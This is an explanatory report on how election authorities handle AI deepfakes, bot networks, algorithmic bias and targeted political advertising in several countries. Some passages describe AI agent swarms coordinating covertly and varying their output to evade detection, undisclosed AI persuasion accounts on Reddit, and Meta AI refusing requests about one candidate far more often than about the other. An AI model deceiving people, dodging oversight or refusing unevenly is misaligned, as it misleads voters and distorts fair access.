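Under the Public Official Election Act, South Korea's election commission can, without a judge's approval, ask a website or platform to delete content that breaks election law. Although the act calls this a request, it is in practice a removal order, because the company must comply without delay and faces a fine if it refuses. The company or the person who posted the content can object within three days, but the objection goes to the same commission. In the last three days of a campaign, an objection may therefore come too late to matter.

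The commission began enforcing Korea's deepfake ban as soon as it took effect, and reported 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February 2024, nearly two months before that year's parliamentary election. It could work this quickly partly because the ban is broad. Officials have to decide whether a realistic item is AI-made campaign material, but not whether it is false or harmful.

India's Election Commission relies on officials with powers under the Information Technology Act. For the 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, it told platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of learning about it. State officials designated under the Act monitored posts and sent the notices. The deadline's legal force therefore comes from the IT ministry's rules, not the Commission's advisories.

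In a press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Election Commission of India said that officials had identified and acted on more than 11,000 posts since 15 March, or over 300 a day. This total combines removals, police reports, clarifications and rebuttals. It covers posts that broke the campaign code, threatened public order or spread false stories about the voting process, whether or not AI was involved. The Commission did not say how many posts were synthetic, how many were removed or how many removals met the three-hour deadline. About a billion people in India are online (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), so 11,000 posts in five weeks could represent thorough enforcement or very little.

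The press note also reports that voters, parties and candidates lodged 323,099 complaints through the Commission's cVIGIL app, and that officials resolved 96% of them within 100 minutes. This figure is more impressive but even less informative about AI, because the app takes reports of any breach of the campaign code, online or offline. It shows that the Commission can respond quickly when it has staff on the ground and the violation is visible.

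Independent monitors found gaps in enforcement. Fact-checkers at The Quint, an Indian news site, identified at least 19 AI-made election videos between January and April 2026 that neither the posters nor the platforms had labelled. That is a tiny number beside the Commission's 11,000 cases, but several were on the official accounts of major parties, which are public, few in number and easy to check every day. A monitoring group based in the Netherlands also listed 119 alleged breaches of the campaign code in Assam on which, it said, nobody had acted. Without a list of the Commission's cases, nobody can compare them with the monitors' findings.

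Every online political advertisement in India needs prior approval from a media committee. News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service, reported that parties and candidates can challenge the committee's decisions before an appeal body headed by the state's chief electoral officer. This appeal process does not cover ordinary users whose posts are removed after an official notice.

### Ireland: the Connolly video hour by hour

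Three days before Ireland's presidential election on 24 October 2025, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI version of a newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly had left the race, and a fake Connolly confirmed it. A copy of a well-known political correspondent then said that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president.

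Public accounts give this sequence:

- **Late on Tuesday 21 October:** a member of the Electoral Commission's staff spotted the video, according to Art O'Leary, the commission's chief executive, in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*.
- **Before midnight:** the commission reported it to Meta through a priority channel that the company gives to selected organisations.
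- **Overnight:** the video drew tens of thousands of views on both Facebook and X, as the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported.
- **About 4 am on Wednesday:** O'Leary got up and found that Meta had suspended the account.
- **Wednesday:** Meta confirmed that it had removed the account for breaking its rules against impersonation. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted the platform and reminded it of its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

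The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video was live for almost 12 hours, with nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares, and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after another newspaper, the Irish Independent, contacted the company.

O'Leary later told a parliamentary committee that the commission had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. These accounts cannot all be right. If the video was up for 12 hours and gone by 4 am, it went up at about 4 pm on Tuesday, and the commission took hours to notice it. If the commission spotted it within minutes, late on Tuesday evening, 12 hours online would mean that it was still up on Wednesday morning, after O'Leary says the account was suspended. The 12 hours may be a rough estimate.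 Meta's records would show how long the video was online.

The spread is also uncertain. Vijay Rangarajan's figure of several hundred thousand views over three days is about ten times the Facebook count, so he may have been including copies on X and elsewhere. Meta could take down the account on its platform within hours, but it could not remove the copies on X. O'Leary told the committee that relations with the platforms were mostly good but that "some actors" were less willing to cooperate.

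### The powers Ireland's commission did not have

No Irish body could order the video's removal under election law. Part 5 of the Electoral Reform Act 2022 would let the Electoral Commission issue notices requiring platforms to take down, correct or label false information about the electoral process, and act against manipulative accounts, but the government had not brought it into force by the time of the vote. The Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide* called it vital legislation. The commission could monitor, inform voters and use its contacts at the platforms. It had published guidance for platforms on deceptive AI content in November 2024, but the guidance carried no penalties.

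Coimisiún na Meán has legal powers over platforms such as Meta, but its chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that its role was not to ask for the video's removal. The regulator assesses whether platforms acted properly, looking at their systems rather than single posts, and reports to the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. The Irish body that wanted the video taken down had no power to order it.

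More power would probably not have made Meta act much faster that night. When a member of parliament asked whether more power would have helped the commission get ahead of the video, O'Leary said that nobody knows where such items will come from and that he was happy with the response. An order would have mattered more on X, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, or if Meta had refused to act.

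Researchers at EDMO Ireland, part of an EU-backed network that studies disinformation, often got no result from platforms during the same campaign. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, report that they flagged 177 posts and accounts through a special election channel, and that the platforms acted on half. The companies were not obliged to act on any of them. Results varied widely with the type of content:

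| Type of content | Items flagged | Platforms' response |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal election-day content | 49 | Removed or blocked all of it in Ireland |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | Acted on half |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | Acted on 9 |
| Electoral disinformation | 85 | Acted on 13 |

Excluding the illegal election-day items, platforms acted on only about three in ten of the items that researchers reported. The election-day items were probably also the easiest to judge, since they included pictures of spoiled ballots, which Irish law bans publishing. Still, the results suggest that a platform is much more likely to act on a request when a clear law supports it. Only YouTube and TikTok acted on any of the reported AI content. Meta acted on none of it, though it had suspended the Connolly account overnight, so the status of whoever makes a request may matter as much as its content.

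### Correcting instead of removing

The Connolly video was well suited to a correction because the commission knew it was false and every news outlet could repeat that within minutes. Connolly also denounced the video herself. Unlike removal, a correction reaches people who have already seen a fake, and it leaves the evidence in place. An authority can withdraw a mistaken correction, but a genuine recording removed two days before the vote may never regain its audience.

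O'Leary expects the most dangerous fakes to appear in the last few days of a campaign, when there is little time to debunk them. A public correction can also alert many people to a video they would otherwise not have seen, so an authority may do better to ignore a fake with a few hundred views. In Ireland, O'Brien and Culloty found that the platforms did a poor job of directing users to official information or corrections.

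When an authority cannot check a claim itself, the candidate usually has to reply. Brazil's 1997 elections act gives candidates a right of reply. A court can order a reply to a false or insulting message, and an online reply must stay up for at least twice as long as the original. India's 11,000 actions included clarifications and rebuttals, but the Commission did not publish how many people saw them.

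Labels, the remedy open to Farias, are a milder option. They work for satire but not for a fake withdrawal announcement, because a label on the Connolly video would have left a false statement about the election in circulation.

### Penalties that arrive after the vote

Removing content stops further harm but doesn't punish anyone. South Korea has some of the heaviest penalties on paper. Violating its deepfake ban is punishable by up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Brazil can revoke a candidacy or remove someone from office. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026) treats unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, if the circumstances justify it, also as abuse of political and economic power.

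The most serious Brazilian cases take years. In October 2026, the TSE had 12 open investigations into possible abuse of power in the presidential race. These require much more evidence than its quick decisions on posts, and lawyers for the campaigns told Meio News that they expected rulings close to the 2030 election, when a president elected in 2026 would have almost finished the four-year term. A ruling could still keep a politician out of the next race, and knowing that may make campaigns behave better, but it would come too late to give the 2026 voters a fair contest.

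The New Hampshire robocall shows how slow punishment can be even when investigators know who was responsible. Voters received the calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, and Steven Kramer admitted commissioning them. On 8 February the federal communications regulator ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices. It proposed the $6 million fine in May and confirmed it in September, eight months after the primary. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls, agreed in August to pay $1 million. Kramer was acquitted in the state trial in June 2025, after Biden had abandoned his campaign and left office.

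The regulator succeeded where the prosecutors failed partly because it had an easier case to prove. Its fine was based on false caller identification, which phone records can establish. The prosecutors had to prove voter suppression and impersonation of a candidate, charges that depended on disputed legal definitions. An authority that wants quick penalties should therefore base them on conduct that leaves a record, such as omitting a label or falsifying the sender.

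Kramer was also unusually easy to pursue because he was American and had come forward. Connolly filed a formal complaint with the Electoral Commission, but the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) quoted the lawyer Jane Bourke as saying that any meaningful legal action over the video would be difficult. Courts cannot fine an account with no known owner, and police need another country's help to reach someone abroad.

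Brazilian courts have two ways to handle fakes whose makers are anonymous, and both can punish the wrong person. One is to penalise whoever spread the fake. In the Pernambuco case, the judges considered it irrelevant who had made the videos, because screenshots showed that the two defendants had shared them. This makes cases much easier to prove, but it might also punish an ordinary voter who shared a clip believing it was real.

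The other way is to act against whoever gained. Under a 1990 law on eligibility for office, a court can cancel the candidacy of someone who directly benefited from an abuse of power, even if another person committed it. This stops candidates from leaving the abuse to their supporters, but it also gives opponents or foreign governments a reason to post illegal material in favour of a candidate they want disqualified. Romania's Constitutional Court went further in 2024 and annulled the whole first round of its presidential election, which voided the result for every candidate and voter.

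## Bots, coordinated accounts and ranking algorithms

A court can order a platform to remove a fake video because the video itself breaks a rule. But if one office runs 10,000 accounts to make a candidate look popular, every post may be a lawful opinion, and removing a few changes little. A platform can create a similar false impression without fake accounts. A change to its ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees, may suddenly make one candidate seem far more popular than another.

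An election authority can rarely establish from outside the platform who controls an account or why a post spread. It sees the posts, but the platform holds the login and payment records, device details and ranking scores that would show this. Lawful campaigning can also look like a bot network. A party may ask thousands of members to share a video on the same evening, and a candidate's fans may do so without being asked.

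### What AI agents add

Older bot networks could often be detected because their accounts copied the same text, posted at the same minute and rarely answered anyone. Language models can now write a different post for every account. AI agents, programs that use such a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can also keep up an invented character for months, remember earlier conversations and change tactics when a message fails. In a January 2026 article in Science, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues called networks of such agents "AI swarms". They warn of what the technology makes possible but do not count swarms already in use.

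Experiments support parts of the warning. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. The accounts posted well over 1,000 comments, some written as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. They dropped their plans to publish after protests about the lack of consent, so the persuasion result was never peer reviewed.

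In October 2025 Luca Luceri, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported on a simulated social network in which some AI agents shared a campaign goal and others played ordinary users. The campaign agents promoted one another's posts without human direction. Telling them which other agents were on their side produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy.

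As the agents in the simulation became better organised, their messages grew more alike and they shared posts at more similar times. Investigators can look for both patterns, which existing detection methods already use. An operator who knows this can instruct the agents to vary their wording and timing, though this would probably make the campaign less effective. Login and payment records would still connect the accounts, but only the platform has them.

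Evidence from real elections is thinner. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that described AI-assisted influence work around Taiwan's 2024 election. The company denied running bot networks.

### Registering campaign accounts in the Philippines

In September 2024, the Philippine Commission on Elections (COMELEC) issued Resolution 11064 for the elections of 12 May 2025. It required candidates, parties and campaign teams to register their official social media accounts, websites and podcasts by mid-December and to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. It also banned the use of fake accounts, bots and coordinated accounts to spread false information about the election. Violations were election offences, which can lead to prison and disqualification.

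The commission gave campaigns nearly eight months' notice. *Elections in the Age of Information Laws* (Leaver, 2026), a study for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, cites an international standard against significant rule changes within six months of a vote, because election authorities need time to plan and hire staff.

Registration makes it hard for a campaign to disown a listed account. If a campaign runs an unlisted account, investigators can prove a breach without judging whether its posts were true. But they still have to prove that the campaign runs the account, because a campaign that wants to hide one will not register it.

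COMELEC originally meant the duty to cover private accounts that mainly promoted a candidate, but after criticism it exempted private individuals in November 2024. The exemption protects ordinary supporters but leaves out much of the Philippine problem. Leaver describes a commercial influence industry that connects politicians with public relations firms and paid influencers, and that grew under President Rodrigo Duterte between 2016 and 2022. Paid influencers are real people using their own accounts, so neither a list of official accounts nor a ban on bots covers those who are paid secretly. An authority would need to trace the payments, which is a job for campaign finance investigators.

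Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, told Reuters in April 2025 that about a third of the X accounts it had examined in arguments over Duterte's arrest were fake, and that such accounts had moved on to the election. Outsiders cannot check how the company classified the accounts.

Leaver's team interviewed COMELEC, journalists, academics and civil society groups around the 2025 elections. They described laws that often missed the causes of manipulation but allowed officials to target journalists, activists and critics. This criticism applies to the whole legal framework, including the cybercrime act and criminal libel, so it is little evidence of what Resolution 11064 achieved by itself.

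### Brazil's ban on boosting by bots

Dias Toffoli, a judge on Brazil's electoral court (TSE), told a seminar in the Dominican Republic in July 2026 that boosting by chatbots or robots is completely forbidden, whether or not the content is fake. The party or candidate has to do the boosting, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The 1997 elections act also limits campaigns to the platform's own promotion tools, so a candidate cannot buy followers or shares from an outside supplier.

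Under the ban, judges don't have to decide what is true, and the rule targets the deception of software posing as popular support. AI agents make its boundary less clear. A party might let an agent run its official account, choose when to post and answer thousands of voters a day. Nobody is pretending to be someone else, but software is spreading the party's messages. Whether that counts as boosting by the party itself depends on whether the rule requires the account to carry the party's name or requires party staff to do the work.

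The court also depends on platforms to determine which accounts are fake, and on how quickly they do so. During the October 2026 presidential runoff, it ordered Meta to complete an investigation of 255 profiles said to be inauthentic, and Meta finished after the deadline.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court used a much more drastic remedy. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the presidential vote of 24 November 2024 with about 23%, or more than 2.1 million votes. He had declared no campaign spending. Responsibility for what happened next was divided among several institutions:

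- **The election authority.** The Central Electoral Bureau ruled that Georgescu's videos had to come down if they lacked the identification code that campaign material must carry. The intelligence files later said that TikTok had left such videos visible in Romania and had not treated him as a political candidate, so its limits on political content did not slow his posts.
- **The security services.** The domestic intelligence service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had previously done little. It also said that one user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.
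- **The media regulator.** The National Audiovisual Council asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok's role.
- **The Constitutional Court.** It ordered a recount and confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence files two days later. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative, two days before the runoff and after voting had begun abroad.

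The court held that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted the vote and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It relied heavily on the declassified files, and Georgescu had no hearing at which he could contest them.

The files compared the operation with Russian campaigns elsewhere but did not publicly show that Moscow had directed it. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported, in December 2024, that tax investigators had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The campaign's videos had ended up helping Georgescu.

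TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that a Republican-led committee of the US House published in February 2026. But TikTok had also reported removing more than 27,000 accounts that promoted Georgescu and a far-right party and were run through a seller of fake engagement. Both statements can be true, because someone outside the campaign could have hired the seller.

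Legal bodies have mostly examined the procedure. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence. The Commission said the court should identify the violations and the evidence for them, and explain how the violations could have affected the result. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's application in March 2025 without assessing the evidence, because the European Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature and did not extend to Romania's presidency.

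TikTok itself found fake engagement, so the evidence for some kind of artificial promotion is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that it changed the result, because nobody has shown how many of the 2.1 million votes came from people who would otherwise have chosen someone else. Annulment requires strong evidence on that point because it also cancels the votes of people no campaign misled, and more than nine million Romanians had voted.

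Nicușor Dan won Romania's new election in May 2025, after the electoral bureau had barred Georgescu from standing. An enforceable order in mid-November 2024 requiring TikTok to treat Georgescu's videos like those of other candidates would have burdened voters far less. The electoral bureau had identified the missing codes, but it could not make TikTok act on them.

### The case against Meta in Brazil

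Brazil's electoral court had the power to act against a platform during an election, and used it in 2026 when it ruled for President Lula's side in a challenge against Meta. Flávio Bolsonaro had led Lula by 47% to 45% in the first round on 4 October. Lula's coalition then complained that Meta was restricting posts by his campaign and its supporters without explanation while giving pro-Bolsonaro accounts artificial reach. The campaign also reported that Meta AI, WhatsApp's AI tool, refused to create images supporting Lula but produced them for his opponent (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta*).

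Meta denied favouring Flávio Bolsonaro but acknowledged errors affecting Lula's advertising account, according to IstoÉ Dinheiro's *Meta nega ao TSE favorecimento a Flávio Bolsonaro e reconhece falhas* (2026). The company also said that a worldwide fault had disrupted its view counts for 18 hours on 7 October, affecting all kinds of posts.

On 15 October the judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. The full court unanimously confirmed his order the next day, nine days before the runoff, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos* (Richter, 2026). The coalition had also wanted Meta to double the reach of Lula's content as compensation, but the court did not order that.

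The interim decision contained 17 orders. Their legal basis was a duty of care in the court's standing campaign resolution, which requires platforms to protect the integrity of the election. They told Meta how to run its systems and did not touch what anyone had said. Some were prohibitions, such as not reducing the distribution of posts about either candidate, leaving them out of recommendations or restricting searches, except where the law allows it. Others made Meta repair specific faults or hand over information. Bellizze's vote of November, in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), assesses what the company did:

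| Compliance | What Meta had to do |
|---|---|
| Done | Keep only the candidates' official profiles out of recommendations; lift mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's ad account; deliver promotion the campaign had paid for and not received; check the AI labels on 1,204 posts |
| Done late | Suspend election ads bought by people with no right to buy them; finish the investigation of the 255 profiles; supply information about other users' accounts |
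| Done in part | Stop reducing the distribution of political posts; have people review automated restrictions on the candidates' ad accounts; list the suspended ads; switch off paid promotion at the legal deadline; correct the labelling of synthetic content; apply the same criteria to both candidates in Meta AI; report on complaints; supply technical data on reach and filters |
| Not done | Report within 48 hours on the steps it had taken |

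Meta did best on repairs that either side could check, such as a restored advertising account. Compliance with the central prohibition, on reducing distribution, was much harder to verify. As evidence that it had complied, Meta offered general statements that it treated both candidates equally. About a fifth of the entries in its list of suspended ads were also incomplete.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from Meta's own data, which showed that its AI tool refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before the company corrected it. The summary of the vote does not name the candidates, but the gap matches the coalition's complaint about Lula.

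Even a gap that large may not have been deliberate. Richter quotes Meta as saying that it had temporarily blocked images of candidates to comply with Brazil's election rules, and had then extended the block to requests that used only a first name and a ballot number. The filter may have recognised "Lula" but often missed a common name like Flávio. Whatever the cause, voters would have seen a tool that worked for one side, so the court had good reason to order a correction.

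### What the full court decided

The other six judges followed Bellizze's vote on 10 November, making it the court's decision, as Richter (2026) reported in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*. The court fined Meta R$7.5 million (about $1.46 million) for failing to comply properly with its orders, but did not find that Meta had favoured Bolsonaro. The six included Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, so the ruling is harder to dismiss as partisan.

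The fine covers three days at R$500,000 and six days at R$1 million. Bellizze based it on Meta's conduct as a whole: its delays, incomplete compliance and lack of transparency. Some of the information was in a foreign language, and some was too heavily aggregated for the court to check. He rejected a separate penalty for disrespecting the court (Macia, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, 2026). The money goes to the public fund for political parties, not to Lula's party (Jornal de Brasília, *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual*, 2026).

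Meta earned about $200 billion in 2025, so the fine equals roughly four minutes of revenue. The daily rate could have mattered more if it had kept rising before the runoff until the company handed over usable data. The court set the total more than two weeks after the vote, too late to change what voters saw.

The coalition had used the summary procedure in Article 96 of the 1997 elections act, which exists to resolve disputes about campaign advertising quickly. The complainant must present the proof at the start, and there is no time for expert examination or complicated technical evidence. Bellizze therefore checked Meta's compliance against the documents in the file, including confidential ones, and nobody examined the ranking system itself. He wrote that finding an intention to favour a candidate would require strong proof, which the summary procedure could not provide.

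That procedure was reasonable in October, because a full technical inquiry would have run far past the runoff and the coalition mainly wanted any unequal treatment to stop. But after the vote, it left the more serious accusation unresolved. According to Richter, the court will keep investigating whether Meta favoured any candidacy and has set no date for a final judgment. Brazil's Federal Police opened a separate inquiry on the day of the ruling, after an order from the Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino. It covers possible foreign interference and the manipulation of algorithms, as Lourenço (2026) reported in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*.

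### What would prove that an algorithm was biased

Britain's Electoral Commission has raised a similar suspicion but cannot pursue it. In October 2026 its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the Commission thought it had detected some algorithmic bias in social media campaigns, but he did not name the platform or publish the evidence. Ball reports his warning that if an algorithm suddenly shows people only those neighbours who hold one political view, they will think their neighbours have changed their minds. Rangarajan said British law currently offers no solution. British parties have no equivalent of the Brazilian process, in which a coalition could take its complaint to a judge and get an order before the runoff.

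The figures that campaigns usually cite are weak evidence of bias. Meta told the Brazilian court on 6 November that Bolsonaro had posted less often and reached more people per post, while Lula had posted more often and reached more people in total (reported in Richter (2026), *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas*). A neutral algorithm can produce both results. If one candidate publishes 20 videos with a million views each and another publishes 100 videos with 300,000 views each, the first has more views per video but the second has more in total, 30 million against 20 million, so each campaign could cite the figure that supports its complaint.

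Meta also pointed to watch time, likes, comments and competition from other posts. These explain some differences in reach, but they partly depend on the algorithm. A video that the system shows to few people gets few comments, and the system may then show it to even fewer as a result. An investigator who simply adjusts for comments could therefore hide the effect of an earlier restriction.

Reports from outside observers justify an investigation, but they too cannot distinguish a hidden restriction from a technical fault or a weaker campaign. *ONU aponta falta de isenção da Meta em eleição brasileira* (Balduino, 2026) reports that in October, experts appointed by the United Nations cited international observers who had found unequal treatment on Meta's platforms, including temporary interruptions to campaign accounts and much lower reach for one candidate.

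Independent researchers can sometimes identify when views of posts changed without being able to establish why. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian academics, found that views of Elon Musk's posts on X rose sharply from about 13 July 2024 compared with those of other prominent accounts. A change to the algorithm would explain the jump, but Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that day, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump, and this could have increased public interest in Musk. In Brazil, a comparison of views before and after the 7 October fault would include 18 hours of bad data.

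An authority would need evidence from inside the platform to settle such a claim:

- **A record of changes.** This should list every new ranking rule, filter and manual restriction during the campaign, with the time, the person who approved it and the accounts it affected. If reach fell just after a restriction began, investigators would know where to look.
- **Delivery data for individual posts.** For a random sample from each side, the platform should give the number of people who saw the post, how often they saw it, and any restriction that applied. Separating people from views deals with Meta's point about repeated viewing.
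- **A repeat run without the suspected restriction.** Engineers can feed stored data through the ranking system with one filter switched off. The difference between the two runs estimates what the filter did, although it cannot capture how users would have reacted to seeing different posts.
- **Errors on both sides.** Angelo Longo Ferraro, a lawyer for Lula's coalition, argued that Meta's mistakes hurt only one candidate and so formed a pattern. That would be powerful evidence if someone had looked equally hard for mistakes affecting Bolsonaro, but a complaint from Lula's side naturally lists the ones that harmed Lula.
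- **Internal messages.** Only these, or a witness, are likely to show whether someone intended to help a candidate. An authority that just wants to restore equal treatment does not need them.

Meta denied treating the presidential candidates unequally (Pontes, 2026, *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais*), and attached a technical document to its filing of 19 October to show how its systems ensured equal treatment. A company's description of its own safeguards cannot replace the records, because a filter may not work as its designers intended. For example, Meta's stated policy applied to both candidates, and only the refusal counts showed how differently Meta AI had treated them.

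Authorities could set the format of this data months before a campaign. In its next revision of the rules, Brazil's court could require daily reports in Portuguese, broken down by candidate and post, and order platforms to preserve ranking logs. It could also appoint experts in advance and have them agree to keep trade secrets confidential. These experts could tell judges within days whether a filter was treating two candidates differently, though they would probably still not settle a question of intent in the three weeks between two rounds of voting.

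## Microtargeting and online political advertising

The Brazilian case against Meta concerned the platform's own choices about who saw a candidate's posts. With paid advertising, the campaign makes many of those choices by telling the platform whom to reach, so two neighbours can receive different messages from the same candidate.

### How a targeted campaign works

Imagine a candidate for mayor who wants to win over tenants with young children. Her campaign goes through five steps:

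1. It collects data from doorstep canvassing, petitions and its website and, where the law allows, from the electoral register and commercial data brokers.
2. It infers traits that people have not disclosed, such as whether they rent or which party they lean towards. Platforms and brokers can work out political opinions by combining data that look harmless, as Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller, in *Navigating the European Union’s Digital Regulatory Framework*, point out.
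3. It chooses an audience, for example by uploading a contact list or asking the platform to find "lookalikes", users who resemble its known supporters.
4. It generates variants of the message. A language model can write a separate version for each group, or for each person, at almost no cost.
5. The platform delivers the advertisements. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, describes algorithms that show an advertisement more often to people who have clicked on similar political content and spend more of the budget where most people click. The final audience can therefore be narrower than the one the campaign chose.

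An election authority usually sees little of this:

| Step | Election authority | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Misuse of the electoral register, if it controls access | Can inspect the files, stop their use and impose a fine |
| Inferring traits | Nothing | Can examine the data and the predictions, and stop unlawful profiling |
| Choosing an audience | The money spent, often only after the vote | Can check uploaded lists and the legal grounds for using them |
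| Generating variants | A missing label or unlawful claim, if someone reports it | Only the personal data used for tailoring |
| Delivery | Whatever the platform puts in a public archive | Can examine the platform's use of personal data |

Data protection authorities regulate targeting because it consists mostly of processing personal data, which they already supervise in shops, banks and hospitals. Election authorities mainly have powers over candidates, campaign money and voting. After the 2016 Brexit referendum, two British regulators each brought a case that the other had no power to bring. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission fined the Vote Leave campaign £61,000 for breaking spending rules, in a case about payments to a company that placed targeted advertisements. Three months later the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Facebook £500,000 for failing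 to protect the user data that reached Cambridge Analytica.

Brazil's electoral court has gone further into data protection than most election authorities. Since 2024 its campaign rules have let judges order campaigns for the most important offices to assess the privacy risks of their data use.

### Hungary's 2022 election

In Hungary, the division left a gap. Human Rights Watch found that before the April 2022 parliamentary election, the government used contact details that people had given the state for other purposes, such as registering for a Covid-19 vaccination, to send messages favouring the ruling party, Fidesz. Becker Castellaro and colleagues blame a weak data protection framework and a lack of enforcement. They also cite evidence that advertisers used contact lists and lookalike audiences on social media without any clear sign that the people concerned had freely consented.

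The government's messages raised separate legal questions about whether the state could reuse vaccination data and whether it was campaigning for the ruling party. An election official can judge the content of such an email but cannot tell from it where the address came from, which a data protection official can trace. However, a fine for misusing the address does not improve the opposition's chances in the vote.

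Becker Castellaro and colleagues recommend closer cooperation between election and data protection authorities, which would help in a country where both want to act. In Hungary, Human Rights Watch found that neither the election bodies nor the data protection authority was independent enough in practice. A joint investigation there could have been as passive as two separate ones. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a network of rights groups, concluded that enforcement had to come from the EU.

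### What the EU regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It is based on the EU's powers over the single market and data protection, because elections remain largely a national matter. It covers print, broadcast and online advertising, but other laws govern whether the content is true.

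A message counts as political advertising if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Personal opinions are exempt, and so is editorial content that nobody has paid for. The rule for other advertisers can cover an environmental group's advertisement about a pending bill. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) report in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* that campaign groups and companies both consider this rule too broad.

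Publishers must label every political advertisement with its sponsor, the vote it concerns and whether it was targeted. A linked notice gives the amount paid, whether the money came from outside the EU, and the main targeting criteria, including any use of AI to choose or reach the audience. Companies that sell political advertising services must keep their records for seven years. The European Commission must also run a public archive of online political advertisements, and large platforms must supply their advertisements to it from the moment of publication. The Commission adopted technical rules for the archive's data on 9 April 2026, but in May Bressanelli and Bernardi still listed setting up the archive as a future task.

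The limits on targeting apply to online advertising, and an advertiser must meet all three of these conditions:

- The data came from the person concerned, not from a broker or another third party.
- That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- Nobody used sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or ethnic origin, to profile that person.

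A voter cannot consent to profiling by political opinion, because advertisers must meet all the conditions for targeting. Becker Castellaro and colleagues instead describe consent as lifting the ban on sensitive data. Advertisers also may not target anyone they know is at least a year under voting age. A party's newsletters to its members and subscribers are exempt only if the party does not use personal data to select who gets which message. A party that had AI rewrite its newsletter for each subscriber's interests would probably lose that exemption.

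In the three months before a vote, only EU citizens, foreign residents who have the right to vote in it, and EU organisations not controlled from outside the EU may buy advertising about it. The rule relies on sponsors' own declarations. The seller must ask for one and insist on a correction if it is obviously wrong, but a foreign company may still evade the rule by hiding behind a local page.

Fines can reach 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be around $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, although a national authority must set the fine in proportion to the breach. Breaches of the targeting rules fall under data protection law, which caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

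### Who enforces it

Data protection authorities supervise the targeting rules. For the remaining rules, each country names one or more authorities, which may include its election authority. Ireland has named three, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation* explains. The media regulator supervises platforms with their main establishment in Ireland, while the Electoral Commission is the national contact point for other countries. According to HAKOM's *The Agency for Media Appointed as National Contact Point* (2026), Croatia passed its implementing act only in March 2026 and gave the contact role to its media agency.

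The Irish arrangement matters beyond Ireland because a company answers to the authorities of the country where it has its main establishment, which for Meta, Google and TikTok is Ireland. If another country's authority suspects a breach, it notifies the Irish one, which then has up to a month to report its assessment. For comparison, Hungary's official campaign in 2026 lasted 50 days. The regulation sets shorter deadlines for companies. In the last month before a vote, a large platform must process a complete complaint about an advertisement within 48 hours, and must give authorities any information it holds within the same period.

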